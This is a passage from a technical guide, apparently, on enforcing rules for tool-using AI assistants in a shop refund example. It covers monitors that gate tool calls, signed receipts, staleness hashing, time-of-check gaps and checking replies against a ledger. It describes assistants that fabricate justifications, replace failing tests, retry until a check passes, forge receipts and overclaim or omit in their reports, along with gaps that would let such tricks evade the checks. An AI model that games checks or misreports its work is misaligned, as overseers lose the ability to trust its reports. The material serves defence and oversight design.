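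Back-translation can catch more errors. A model turns the finished rule back into ordinary language, and a judge model compares the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied the method to 31 translation errors and found 26 of them, or 24 with a judge from a different model family. The rules with missed errors had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Human reviewers are also likely to overlook these errors. The same system enforces a duty that the policy states with "must" only as a permission, so the software allows the step but doesn't require it.

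Another safeguard is to test the rules on example conversations. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a company's manual into rules while a second writes sample traces and labels each as allowed or forbidden. Ordinary software checks whether the rules give the same results as the labels and sends any disagreement back to the models. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement, since both models can misread the manual in the same way.

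The solver can help find rules that are too strict. If the shop's rules contradict each other outright, no trace satisfies them, not even an empty one, and Agent-C refuses every call. Testing the rules against an empty trace exposes this before any customer is affected. The test doesn't expose circular rules, such as one requiring an order lookup before the identity check and another requiring the identity check before the lookup, because an assistant that does neither obeys both. To find such a pair, the shop can temporarily add a rule that a refund must occur and use the solver to check whether any trace still satisfies the whole set.

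### Why a monitor that refuses cannot make a step happen

Everything so far prevents a step from happening too early. The shop also wants to make sure that some steps do happen, for example that a customer who passes both checks gets her money. Schneider's 2000 paper shows why this is a different kind of problem. It examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule.

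A monitor sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can't predict the next ones. The program may also halt at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a partial run that is acceptable only if another step follows, because that step may never come. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that fit these limits are safety properties, rules that "nothing bad happens". More exactly, whenever a run breaks a safety property, there is a point in the run after which no continuation could repair it. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

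"No refund before an identity check" is a safety property, because once a refund goes out without the check, no later step can undo the violation. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run could still satisfy it. However long the customer has waited, the payment could still be the next step.

Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than provide the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing. Returning a refusal to the program so it can try another step, as the shop's gate does, doesn't make more rules enforceable.

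Adding a deadline doesn't always help either. "Paid within 24 hours" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor could only prevent that moment from arriving by stopping time, which it can't do. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends the theory to separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's monitor can only observe time passing and the customer closing the chat window.

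Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in practice. They sorted the errors of their simulated project agents into six types. Their gate prevented agents from repeating a finished step or carrying out a cancelled one, and it blocked premature steps as long as its list of prerequisites was right. But it could not prevent the model from omitting a step that the user had requested.

### Monitors that can do more than refuse

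Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only let a step through or stop it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

One example is the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds back each action but signals to the program that it has gone through. When the program writes the audit record, the monitor releases all the held actions. If the program never writes the record, no action takes effect, and a run with no actions obeys the rule. Databases handle transactions in a similar way, saving either all the changes or none.

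This only works for actions that the monitor can postpone without anyone noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue, so the monitor can't pretend to have sent it. A refund is similar if the assistant has to tell the customer the bank's reference number. A monitor also can't insert an action if it lacks something the action needs, such as a secret key. Even the stronger monitors can't enforce some simple-sounding rules, such as requiring every opened resource to close eventually. If several can be open at once, a program can always open a new one before closing the last.

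The harness can run some of the shop's steps itself. `check_eligibility` needs only an order number and an amount, both of which are in the model's refund request. When the request arrives without an eligibility pass, the harness can run the check and continue if it passes. It can't do the same for `verify_identity`, because only the customer can supply her details. So the shop should probably automate the eligibility check and leave the model the steps that involve talking to the customer.

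### A gate on finishing

The usual fix is to make the model call a tool, such as `finish`, to close a request, and to gate that tool like any other. The rule "the assistant must pay the approved refund" then becomes "the assistant may not close the request until the refund has gone out", which is a safety property that a monitor can enforce.

According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a policy without temporal operators (terms such as "eventually") can require an earlier step but not a later one. Agent-C can require a later step with an `After` rule. When the model ends the conversation, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace, after which no tool can run, and calls the solver again. If the required step is missing, it can no longer happen, so the test fails.

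But Agent-C then ends the run with an error status and no final answer, rather than sending the model back to work. Its proof that complete runs obey the rules covers only runs that end with the safe marker. In its formal description, any plain text for the user ends the run, which would be awkward for a shop whose assistant has to ask questions. A separate `finish` tool avoids this.

MENTOR keeps the task open instead. Anand and colleagues use the example of a manual for booking business trips. The assistant has to check the distance first, may not book a flight for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and there is no economy seat. In the traces they examined, assistants without safeguards often made up an urgent reason or never booked anything. MENTOR treats the requested booking as an open duty from the start, and software refuses the `done` call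 until a booking succeeds.

Refusing a call is not enough, because an assistant that receives no advice may repeat the call until it runs out of attempts. MENTOR therefore works out in advance which calls bring the task closer to completion. It treats the task as a game in which the assistant chooses a call and the outside world determines the result, and it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that would help meet a requirement that is still unmet. When it refuses a call, it names a useful one. In the trip example, an assistant that tries to book before checking the distance is told to check the distance next. With these measures, small open-weight models complied with the manuals more often than larger commercial models did without them.

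Still, a gate on finishing only stops the assistant from closing an unfinished request. The customer may leave the chat before giving her email address, or the payment service may be down all afternoon. If `finish` accepts only a paid refund, such a request stays open forever, and the model may keep trying at the shop's expense. The shop therefore needs several ways to close a request, each with its own condition.

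| Closing status | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Refunded | A successful refund for this order and amount |
| Declined | A failed eligibility check for this order and amount |
| Customer left | No message from the customer for a set time, which the harness measures |
| Handed to staff | Nothing |

The last status, a handover to staff, must always be available, or some conversations will have no permitted ending. It is also the easiest way for a model to stop early, so the shop should count how often the assistant uses it. If the assistant hands over 8% of 1,000 requests a day and each needs six minutes of staff time, handovers will take up eight hours a day. To limit them, the τ-bench retail policy allows a transfer only when the assistant can't handle the request itself, but that is an instruction, and software would have trouble checking whether the assistant followed it.

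Companies that use ordering rules also limit retries. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a layer that checks each call's prerequisites, its place in the workflow and the number of attempts so far. If the layer refuses a call, the assistant can complete the missing step, change its plan or escalate to a person. The article reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many workflows are escalated.

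If the assistant crashes, it never calls `finish`, so the gate can't detect the unfinished request. The shop can catch it with a timer that finds requests open longer than, say, an hour and puts them in a staff queue. The timer should run on a different machine from the assistant, so that one failure doesn't stop both.

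## Receipts for completed checks, and when they expire

The gate, the list of finished steps and the conditions for closing a request all depend on receipts. All three give wrong results if someone can write a false receipt, or if a true receipt describes an order that has since changed.

### What a receipt contains

After each run of a check, the shop's harness records which check ran, on what subject, with which inputs, with what result and when. It adds a number for the receipt and one for the conversation. Suppose the customer who wants a refund for order 7731 gives her email address and zip code, and `verify_identity` matches them to account 118. The harness writes this receipt:

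```
{
  "receipt":      "r-90412",
  "conversation": "c-5821",
  "check":        "verify_identity",
  "subject":      "account 118",
  "inputs":       "<keyed hash of the email address and zip code>",
  "result":       "pass",
  "time":         "2026-12-04T14:02:11Z",
  "signature":    "<code computed from all the lines above>"
}
```

A receipt's subject comes from the tool's output rather than the model's arguments. Its result records what the check found, not whether the tool ran without an error.

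Receipts for other tools have to distinguish several kinds of failure. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that relays calls between an assistant and its tools and writes a receipt for each call. The receipt distinguishes a normal result, an error that the tool reported, a request that the tool rejected before running, and a crash partway through. Only a normal result can support a later statement that the action succeeded. If `issue_refund` crashes partway through, the receipt can't show whether the money was sent, so the shop's harness should check with the payment service before anyone retries the refund.

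### How a keyed signature stops forgery

A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same value. A plain hash wouldn't protect a receipt, because an assistant that can run code could invent a receipt and hash it. HMAC, the method that Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, defined, adds a secret key:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*( (*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*( (*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m* ) )

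Here *m* is the message, which for a receipt is every line above the signature, and *H* is the hash function. *K* is the key, padded with zeros to the block size of *H* (64 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The constants ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, respectively, each repeated to the same length as *K*. ⊕ is bitwise XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings differ, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

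The harness XORs the key with ipad, prepends the result to the message, and hashes them together. It then XORs the key with opad, prepends the result to the first hash, and hashes again.

To check a receipt, the harness repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. If someone has changed "account 118" to "account 204", the codes differ and the gate refuses the refund. Without the key, a forger can do little better than guess a 256-bit number. Krawczyk and colleagues say the key should be random, secret, at least as long as the hash output (32 bytes for SHA-256), and replaced periodically.

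Receipts need signatures mainly when they pass through a place where the assistant can write. For example, a coding assistant may be able to edit the file that holds the receipts, and a payments system that requires proof of the checks may receive that proof through the assistant. A shop hardly needs signatures if it keeps its receipts in a database that none of the assistant's tools can write to.

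### Which fields the signature must cover

A signature protects only the fields it covers, so the harness has to sign every field that a later decision or statement will rely on. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system whose published signature formula omits two such fields. Its receipts hold a count of the results and a list of facts taken from the tool's output, such as the senders of the emails it found, and software later compares the assistant's claims with both. Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but the formula signs only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and the output. Under the published formula, anyone who could edit a stored receipt could change a count of three emails to five, and the signature would still verify. The hash of the output would expose the change only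 to someone who had kept the output and counted the emails again.

At the shop, if the signature didn't cover `result`, a forger could change a failed identity check to a pass. The easiest solution is to sign the whole receipt except the signature itself.

The harness also needs an unambiguous way to turn the receipt into a single string. If it ran the values together, account 11 with an amount of 8240 and account 118 with an amount of 240 would both produce 118240. Maxwell's program keeps each value next to its field's name and sorts the names. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a system for auditing tests of AI agents, puts the data's length before the data.

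A plain hash does not reliably hide private inputs. The United States has only about 40,000 zip codes, so anyone holding the receipt could hash them all and find the match. Zhu and Chang protect such values using HMAC with a fresh random key for each one, and encrypt each key for an auditor.

Someone can also copy a genuine receipt into the wrong conversation. The signature on yesterday's identity pass still verifies in today's conversation, so the gate must also check that the conversation number matches. Maxwell's log checker rejects any receipt from another session and any log in which the same call number appears twice.

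### Who holds the key

The harness keeps the key hidden from the model. NabaOS, for example, gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's number but not the key.

Keeping the key out of the model's text may not be enough. Maxwell points out that a recorder inside the assistant's own program shares memory and settings with everything else in it, so a hostile plug-in could read the key and forge receipts. Maxwell's program therefore runs as a separate process and removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools it starts. In 40 test calls, divided equally among successes, tool errors, rejections and crashes, the key never reached a tool. If the key is in a file, the program should run under its own user account so that the assistant's other software can't open the file. As with the gate, these protections fail if the assistant has another route to the tools, such as a shell.

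HMAC uses the same key to sign a receipt and to check it, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is harmless as long as the shop's harness does both. If an outside payment company has to check the receipts, a public-key signature is safer, because the company can check receipts with the published key but can't sign them without the private key. Maxwell's receipts use Ed25519, a signature of this type.

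### When the code changes after the test

Suppose a coding assistant runs a project's tests at 10:00 and they pass. At 10:20 it edits the code. The receipt from 10:00 is still a genuine record that the tests passed, but nobody has tested the edited code.

In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a tool that stores each claim with a hash of the code the claim covers and of everything that code depends on. When the hash changes, the claim is stale and somebody has to run the check again. This is more precise than a fixed expiry time, because code can change a minute after a test or stay the same for a year.

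Assay divides a project into modules, normally one per folder, and reads the files to find which modules import which. It then computes two values for each module:

- The content hash covers the names and contents of the module's own files.
- The cone hash covers the content hash together with the cone hashes of the modules it imports directly. A module's cone is the module itself plus everything it depends on, however indirectly.

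Assay starts with the modules that import nothing and works upwards. Modules that import one another in a circle share one cone hash.

A claim records a statement such as "tests pass", the modules it covers, their cone hashes, the evidence, the author and the time. The evidence is what software observed: the command, its exit code, a hash of the full output and, where Assay recognises the format, the number of tests that ran. Assay signs each entry in the append-only ledger with HMAC.

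### The rule worked by hand

An example project has five modules. `chat` imports `refunds` and `text`, `refunds` imports `orders`, and `orders` imports `money`. The example uses addition instead of a real hash function to keep the arithmetic easy. Each module has a content number, and its cone number is the content number plus the cone numbers of its direct imports. Each module has a passing test on record. Someone then edits `orders`, which changes its content number from 25 to 29.

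| Module | Content number | Cone number before | Cone number after | Test result on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `money` | 12 | 12 | 12 | Fresh |
| `text` | 40 | 40 | 40 | Fresh |
| `orders` | 25, then 29 | 25 + 12 = 37 | 29 + 12 = 41 | Stale |
| `refunds` | 31 | 31 + 37 = 68 | 31 + 41 = 72 | Stale |
| `chat` | 56 | 56 + 68 + 40 = 164 | 56 + 72 + 40 = 168 | Stale |

Real hash functions don't add, because two edits could then cancel out.

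The rule invalidates every receipt that an edit could affect. An edit changes the content hash of the module it touches, which changes the cone hash of that module and of every module that imports it, directly or indirectly, up to `chat`. This covers new imports, since adding one means editing a file. The rule also leaves unaffected receipts valid, because a module's cone hash stays the same if nothing in its cone has changed. Tiwari and colleagues prove both statements on the assumption that different code never produces the same hash.

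A simpler rule that hashed each module separately would mark only `orders` as stale, and `refunds`, which uses the edited code, would keep a pass that may no longer be valid. Hashing the whole project would discard the good results for `money` and `text`. Assay's rule tracks dependencies exactly but doesn't distinguish edits that change behaviour from those that don't. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in `orders` makes the same three claims stale, although no test result could change.

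### What the rule costs

Tiwari and colleagues compared the three rules on five public projects. They assumed one claim per module, picked four modules at random to edit, repeated this 100 times and counted the claims each rule would require rechecking. Hashing the whole project requires rechecking every claim each time.

| Project | Modules | Claims that Assay re-verifies | Needed re-checks that per-module hashing misses |
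|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |

Gin has only seven modules, so four edits touch more than half of the project even before counting dependencies. Most of FastAPI's 195 modules are documentation examples that depend on one central package, and a random edit seldom changes anything they use. If each module's tests took two minutes, hashing the whole of FastAPI would require six and a half hours of testing per change, while Assay's rule would require about half an hour.

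The experiment counted claims that the dependency graph marks as out of date but ran no tests, and some of the tests behind those claims would have passed again. Real edits also aren't random, so the percentages for an actual team could be quite different.

### The number of tests may not fall

Assay also controls which changes can go into the main version of the code. For the smallest changes, it requires a fresh "tests pass" claim for each edited module. For larger ones, it requires one for every module the change could affect. Someone other than a claim's author must have accepted it. Changes with a very wide reach also need a person's approval.

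An assistant could satisfy all this by deleting the failing test, since the remaining tests would then really pass on the current code. Assay rejects a claim if fewer tests ran than in earlier evidence on overlapping modules, unless a person has signed off. In one scripted trial, a simulated developer broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the error with a placeholder, ran the real test command and got approval from a careless reviewer. The gate still blocked the change because the test count had dropped.

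The gate blocked all nine scripted attempts to cheat and allowed all three honest changes. However, the same people designed the attempts and the checks, and an assistant could still swap a real test for an empty one without changing the test count. Tiwari and colleagues propose closing that hole by tracking each test by identity. They also say that the gate can't check whether the tests are good enough, which is a separate problem.

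Their paper states several other limits:

- For most languages, Assay finds imports by matching patterns in the text. It can miss imports that a program makes while running, and code that other software generates. A missed import leaves claims fresh that should have expired.
- Folders are coarse units, so a large one makes too many claims stale.
- An assistant that can read the signing key can forge the ledger. The process that runs the tool calls should hold the key, but Assay doesn't enforce this.
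- Nobody has yet measured whether assistants do better work with Assay than without it.

The cone also contains only the project's own files. An outside service can change its behaviour without making any claim stale.

### The order changes before the refund

The shop can have the same problem with an order. At 14:05, `check_eligibility` passes order 7731 for $240, the price of two lamps. At 14:07, a colleague on the phone with the customer's husband refunds one lamp. At 14:08, the model requests `issue_refund` for $240. Every receipt is genuine and has the right order and amount, so the gate allows the call, and the shop refunds a total of $360 on a $240 order.

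Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. With GPT-4o, the average time between a check and the action that relied on it was 1.70 seconds. Merging the check and the action into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, which makes a change in between less likely but still possible. At the shop, the customer may take several minutes to reply between the check and the refund.

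Running the check again just before the payment also leaves a gap if the two are separate steps. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 operations used in running computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they forced a change into the gap, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe with or without the extra check. When changes arrived at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the extra check. So it would catch nearly every case under ordinary conditions, but it wouldn't guarantee that a write is safe.

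The full repair is to test the conditions inside the database operation that commits the shop to the refund:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 240
WHERE  id = 7731
  AND  owner = 118
  AND  status = 'delivered'
  AND  refunded + 240 <= paid
```

The database tests the conditions against the row it is about to change. If the colleague has already refunded $120, the last condition fails, the row doesn't change, and the harness refuses the refund. If the statement succeeds, the harness sends the payment. If the payment then fails, the order is still marked as refunded, so the harness has to reverse the mark.

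A database could instead test whether anything about the order has changed, using a version number that goes up with every edit. Zheng and colleagues compared these approaches on both harmless changes and changes that made the action unsafe.

| What the write tests | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| That nothing in the whole system has changed | 0 | 100% |
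| That the record's version number has not changed | 0 | 80% |
| That the stated conditions still hold | 0 | 0% |

With a version check, the shop would refuse a refund because a colleague had added a delivery note to the order. But a condition protects only against what it covers. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval. The conditions stopped none of the five, while the version check stopped three. A shop that isn't sure it has listed every condition may reasonably prefer the version check and accept the extra refusals.

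The harness has to supply the version number. In a replay of 3,456 requests from three small models, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write when the database used the number the model had written. Some models wrote a different number than they had seen, and it happened to match the changed record. There were no unsafe writes when the database used the number the harness had saved on reading the record.

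The wording of the refusal also affected how often the models retried the same unsafe write. They did so 48.2% of the time when the message included only a new version number, and 1.6% of the time when it included the failed condition and the current value.

Some approvals depend on facts outside the order's own row. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) protects these with a keyed code computed from the exact action, the facts that justified it, and a single-use number. Just before the action, software looks up the facts again and checks all three. The single-use number prevents one approval from being used for two payments. Of 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 had become invalid since their approval. The full check blocked all of these and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Checking only at approval time let all 4,403 through, a code that covered only the action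 let through 60.5% of them, and one that covered only the facts let through 39.0%. In a wider set of attacks, which also changed things the code didn't cover, 25% succeeded.

No database query can confirm that the person typing is still the person who passed the identity check. The shop can only put a time limit on the receipt for that check, perhaps 30 minutes, and ask the customer to verify their identity again when it expires.

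### Entries that are missing

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a receipt, but not that every event has one. Many logs also chain their entries by including in each one a hash of the entry before it. This exposes an edit or a gap in the middle, but not an event that the writer never recorded, and a writer who holds the key can rebuild the whole chain.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm that states, "a person approves every external email." The assistant's signed log for March passes verification and contains three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the same account. The log would be the same whether or not the assistant had also sent an email without approval and left it out, so the log alone can't establish that every email was approved. To support the claim,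 an auditor needs a record that the assistant doesn't write, made at a point every email must pass through.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. One email without an approval is enough if the log of approvals is complete. If a necessary record is lost, Zhao and colleagues' verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question. The fourth email in the example is undecidable because a person might have sent it from the shared account.

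Another email in the example had a confirmation logged only in the assistant's own chat window. The server that issues approvals had none for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy. If the shop lets managers approve exceptions, each approval should likewise name the order and the amount, and it should come through the manager's own login, not through a tool the model calls.

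The payment company already keeps its own record of the shop's refunds, so a program can compare that record with the receipts every night. If a refund has no matching receipts, the money left by a route the gate doesn't cover. If there is a receipt for a refund the payment company never made, a customer is still waiting for the money.

A second record also guards against faults in the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 widely used frameworks for building assistants and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the records showed it.

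The researchers then altered another harness so that it left out a reply in 14 runs and added an invented reply in another 14. The harness's own hash-chain check passed all 28 altered records. A ledger kept outside the harness recorded its traffic with the model and the programs it started, and this ledger exposed all 28 alterations. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

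What the outside ledger can catch depends on where it collects its data. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness rewrite the output of any failing test as a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of traffic with the model also contained the false result. But the ledger had also logged the test program's own exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

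### Discarded attempts

A record can mislead even when every entry is true, if someone has removed the failures. Suppose a test of broken code passes by luck one time in five. An assistant that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and the receipt for that pass is genuine. Assay therefore keeps failed claims in its ledger. The shop needs the same rule for `check_eligibility`, or a model could try different amounts until one passed and leave only that pass on record.

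An auditor can't tell that a failure is missing without knowing how many attempts there were. Before running 30 simulated sales negotiations, Zhu and Chang signed a list of all 30 and issued a ticket for each. Each negotiation ended with a signed receipt, chained to the one before it. When the researchers withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but one ticket had no outcome, so the checker returned "inconclusive coverage" instead of a pass. In a separate test, it flagged a retry that hid an earlier attempt and accepted one where the earlier attempt was still on record. The tickets and receipts took under half a millisecond and about 10 kilobytes per negotiation.

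This method finds gaps only relative to the signed list, so it can't reveal a trial run made before signing or a negotiation that never got a ticket. One operator also held all the keys in the experiment, so the roles were separate in the design but not in practice. Dai and colleagues could check part of their own ledger against an outside record, because the model's provider stores every call. They retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly.

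A coding assistant's harness can apply the same idea to tests by issuing a numbered ticket when a run starts and recording the result on it when the run ends. The tenth receipt then shows that nine runs started before it, and a ticket without a result indicates a run that crashed or that somebody stopped.

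## Writing the report from the record

Even if every receipt for a refund is genuine, the customer can still read something false, because the model writes the reply. The harness can prevent most of this by computing each status from the ledger, showing it in a place the model can't write to, and comparing the model's prose with the receipts before anyone reads it.

### Computing a status from the ledger

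The harness has no need to ask the model whether a check passed. A short function can work it out:

```
function status(check, subject, ledger, now):
    runs = valid ledger entries from this conversation
           for this check and this subject
    if runs is empty:                  return "not run"
    last = the most recent of runs
    if last has no result:             return "unfinished"
    if last.result is not "pass":      return "failed"
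    if last is stale or too old:       return "expired"
    return "passed"
```

As in the gate, the subject comes from the shop's database. The function tests for failure before it tests for age, because otherwise an old failure would show as "expired", which a customer could take for a pass that had lapsed.

A refund needs other statuses, because the payment company may take hours to confirm it. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), on testing software across several devices, gives a pending payment as an example of a state that is neither a success nor necessarily a final failure. Its labels also separate a real failure from a blocked device, a mistake by the testing assistant, and evidence too unclear to support a verdict. The shop needs a similar distinction so that a customer isn't told she failed the identity check when the customer database is down.

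*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard for records of AI evaluations that follows the same principle. Software recomputes every status and rejects any record whose stated values don't match. An unknown outcome never counts as a pass, and a model's judgement never counts as proof. Proof also needs evidence that can show what the assistant did. A user's message can't show this, and a tool's result can only show it together with the call that produced it. At the shop, a customer's message saying "your colleague already verified me" would not change her status.

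A status can't be more specific than the receipts behind it. Zhu and Chang listed 12 claims about their simulated sales negotiations and examined which kinds of evidence could settle them. Generic signed receipts settled none, because they left out inputs or test details that the claims depended on. If the shop's eligibility receipts omitted the amount, no software could determine from them whether a pass covered $240.

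### Displaying it where the model can't write

On a web page, the harness can show the statuses in a panel beside the conversation. The model's text appears only in the chat area, as plain text, so it can't draw a second panel. The model can still type "Identity: passed" in a sentence, so the harness can delete lines that imitate the panel's labels and reserve symbols such as check marks for the panel. An email has no separate area, so the harness has to add the statuses under a heading below the model's text and remove any copy of that heading from the model's text.

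The panel should list every required check, including those that didn't run, because a reply can mislead by leaving something out. Most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports in OverclaimBench misled by omission. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of nine models under pressure, some assistants said they had completed a task after a step had failed, and others left out limitations they knew about. Software that checks the sentences in a reply can't flag a sentence the model never wrote, but the panel shows "Eligibility: not run" whether or not the model mentions it.

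*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the idea to assistants that operate apps through the screen. A separate verifier, rather than the assistant, checks fresh screenshots for visible evidence that the intended change happened and that protected fields kept their values. The interface marks the task complete only after the verifier finds this evidence. Requiring evidence of a change also catches an assistant that claims credit for a result that was already in place when it started.

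### A refund that is still pending

Suppose the customer has passed the identity check, order 7731 is eligible for $240, and the harness has sent the refund to the payment company, which has replied "pending". The panel reads:

```
Identity        passed    email and zip code matched, 14:02
Eligibility     passed    order 7731, $240, 14:05
Refund of $240  pending   sent 14:06, not yet confirmed
```

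The model drafts this reply: "Good news! I've verified your identity, confirmed that the lamps are back in our warehouse, and refunded $240. The money is in your account." The software compares each of the reply's four claims with the ledger.

| Claim in the draft | What the ledger holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | A pass for account 118, which owns the order | Keep |
| Lamps back in the warehouse | No receipt for any such check | Remove |
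| $240 refunded | A refund request with the status "pending" | Correct |
| Money in the customer's account | Nothing, and the shop can't see her bank account | Remove |

The corrected message reads: "Your email address and zip code match the account that placed order 7731. We have sent your $240 refund to our payment company, which has not confirmed it yet."

To get this message, the harness can return the draft to the model with a list of the claims that the ledger contradicts, as a gate returns a refused tool call. If the rewritten draft also contradicts the ledger, the harness can send a fixed message built from the panel. Either way, it has to hold the reply until the comparison is done, so the customer can't watch the text appear word by word.

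Some true sentences also go out of date. If the payment company confirms the refund at 16:30, the panel changes but the sentence in the chat doesn't. The model can instead leave a placeholder, such as `{refund_status}`, for the harness to fill in and update, which gives the model one less chance to misstate the status.

### Finding the claims in the prose

Software has to find the claims in an assistant's answer before it can compare them with receipts. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) uses fixed rules to pick out the claims in the final answer. A hash binds the exact words of each claim to its evidence and to the actions behind it, so a receipt moved to a different claim no longer matches. Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they miss wordings that nobody anticipated. For example, a rule that looks for the word "refund" would miss "You're all set!" when it is used to tell a customer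 that her money has gone out.

A stricter method blocks any factual statement that lacks a reference to the record. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system that automates research, allows a statement only if it rests on at least one registered claim and every claim it rests on has support. *ProCARE* (2026), which automates data studies, also limits how strongly a claim can be worded. A descriptive analysis can support a claim that two things are associated, but not that one causes the other. ProCARE's software removes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations. Someone must still decide which sentences are factual, since a sentence like "Thanks for your patience" needs no reference.

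A second model could match freely worded claims to evidence, but it would make mistakes. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, had an AI assistant compare 2,335 claims about news, climate and science with supplied evidence. It correctly identified the relation between claim and evidence for 68% of them. It sent 89% of the problem claims and 33% of the sound ones back to the author. Most claims about a refund are simpler than these, and the next section covers the refund claims that need judgement.

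### How NabaOS checks a reply

Basu's NabaOS, published in March 2026, combines receipts, labelled claims and a display for the user. It prompts the model to label each factual claim by its source. Basu adapted the labels from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which has classified sources of knowledge since about the second century.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
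| Observed in a tool's output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt exists, its signature is valid, and its count and facts match |
| Inferred from a tool's output | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The receipts contain the facts behind the inference |
| Comparison | "You got more email than last week" | The comparison is valid |
| Quoted from an outside source | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | The assistant fetched a page from that source |
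| Absent | "No emails matched your search" | The search returned nothing |
| Unsupported | An opinion with no tool behind it | Nothing, so the software flags it |

In the second example, labeling the claim as an inference tells the user more than a plain "verified" or "unverified" would. No tool reported that Alice was worried, but the inference may be sensible.

A request passes through six stages:

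1. The user asks for something, such as a search for messages from Alice.
2. The harness runs the tool and writes a signed receipt with the number of results and the main facts.
3. The harness sends the model the request, the tool's output, the receipt's number and an instruction to label its claims.
4. The model writes its reply, followed by a list of its claims. Each has a label and the number of the receipt it relies on.
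5. Ordinary software checks each claim by the rule for its kind.
6. The user sees the reply with trust levels, which are "fully verified", "mostly verified", "partial", "unreliable" and "ungrounded".

NabaOS lets developers choose whether a contradiction blocks the reply or only adds a warning. If the model leaves out the labels, NabaOS treats the whole reply as ungrounded. Claude models supplied the labels about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%.

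Some assistants work through outside services whose tool calls the harness can't monitor, so those calls have no receipts. For these assistants, NabaOS fetches every web address the assistant cites, repeats its calculations and checks for impossible dates. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with under 15 for checking receipts.

### What the NabaOS results are worth

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies. The best alternative, a small trained classifier, caught 68% and raised false alarms on 10%.

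| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS marked claims as "fully verified", "partial" or "unreliable", and 98.7%, 82.5% and 23.4% of them, respectively, were correct. Basu attributes most of the 1.3% of "fully verified" claims that were wrong to tools that returned wrong data. But Basu doesn't report what share of claims were marked "fully verified", and a system that marked only the easiest claims that way could score just as well.

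There are reasons to doubt the exact figures:

- The invented tool calls should all have been caught. The benchmark creates them by citing a call number that doesn't exist, and Basu describes finding them as a deterministic lookup. Basu doesn't explain why the lookup missed 5.8% of them.
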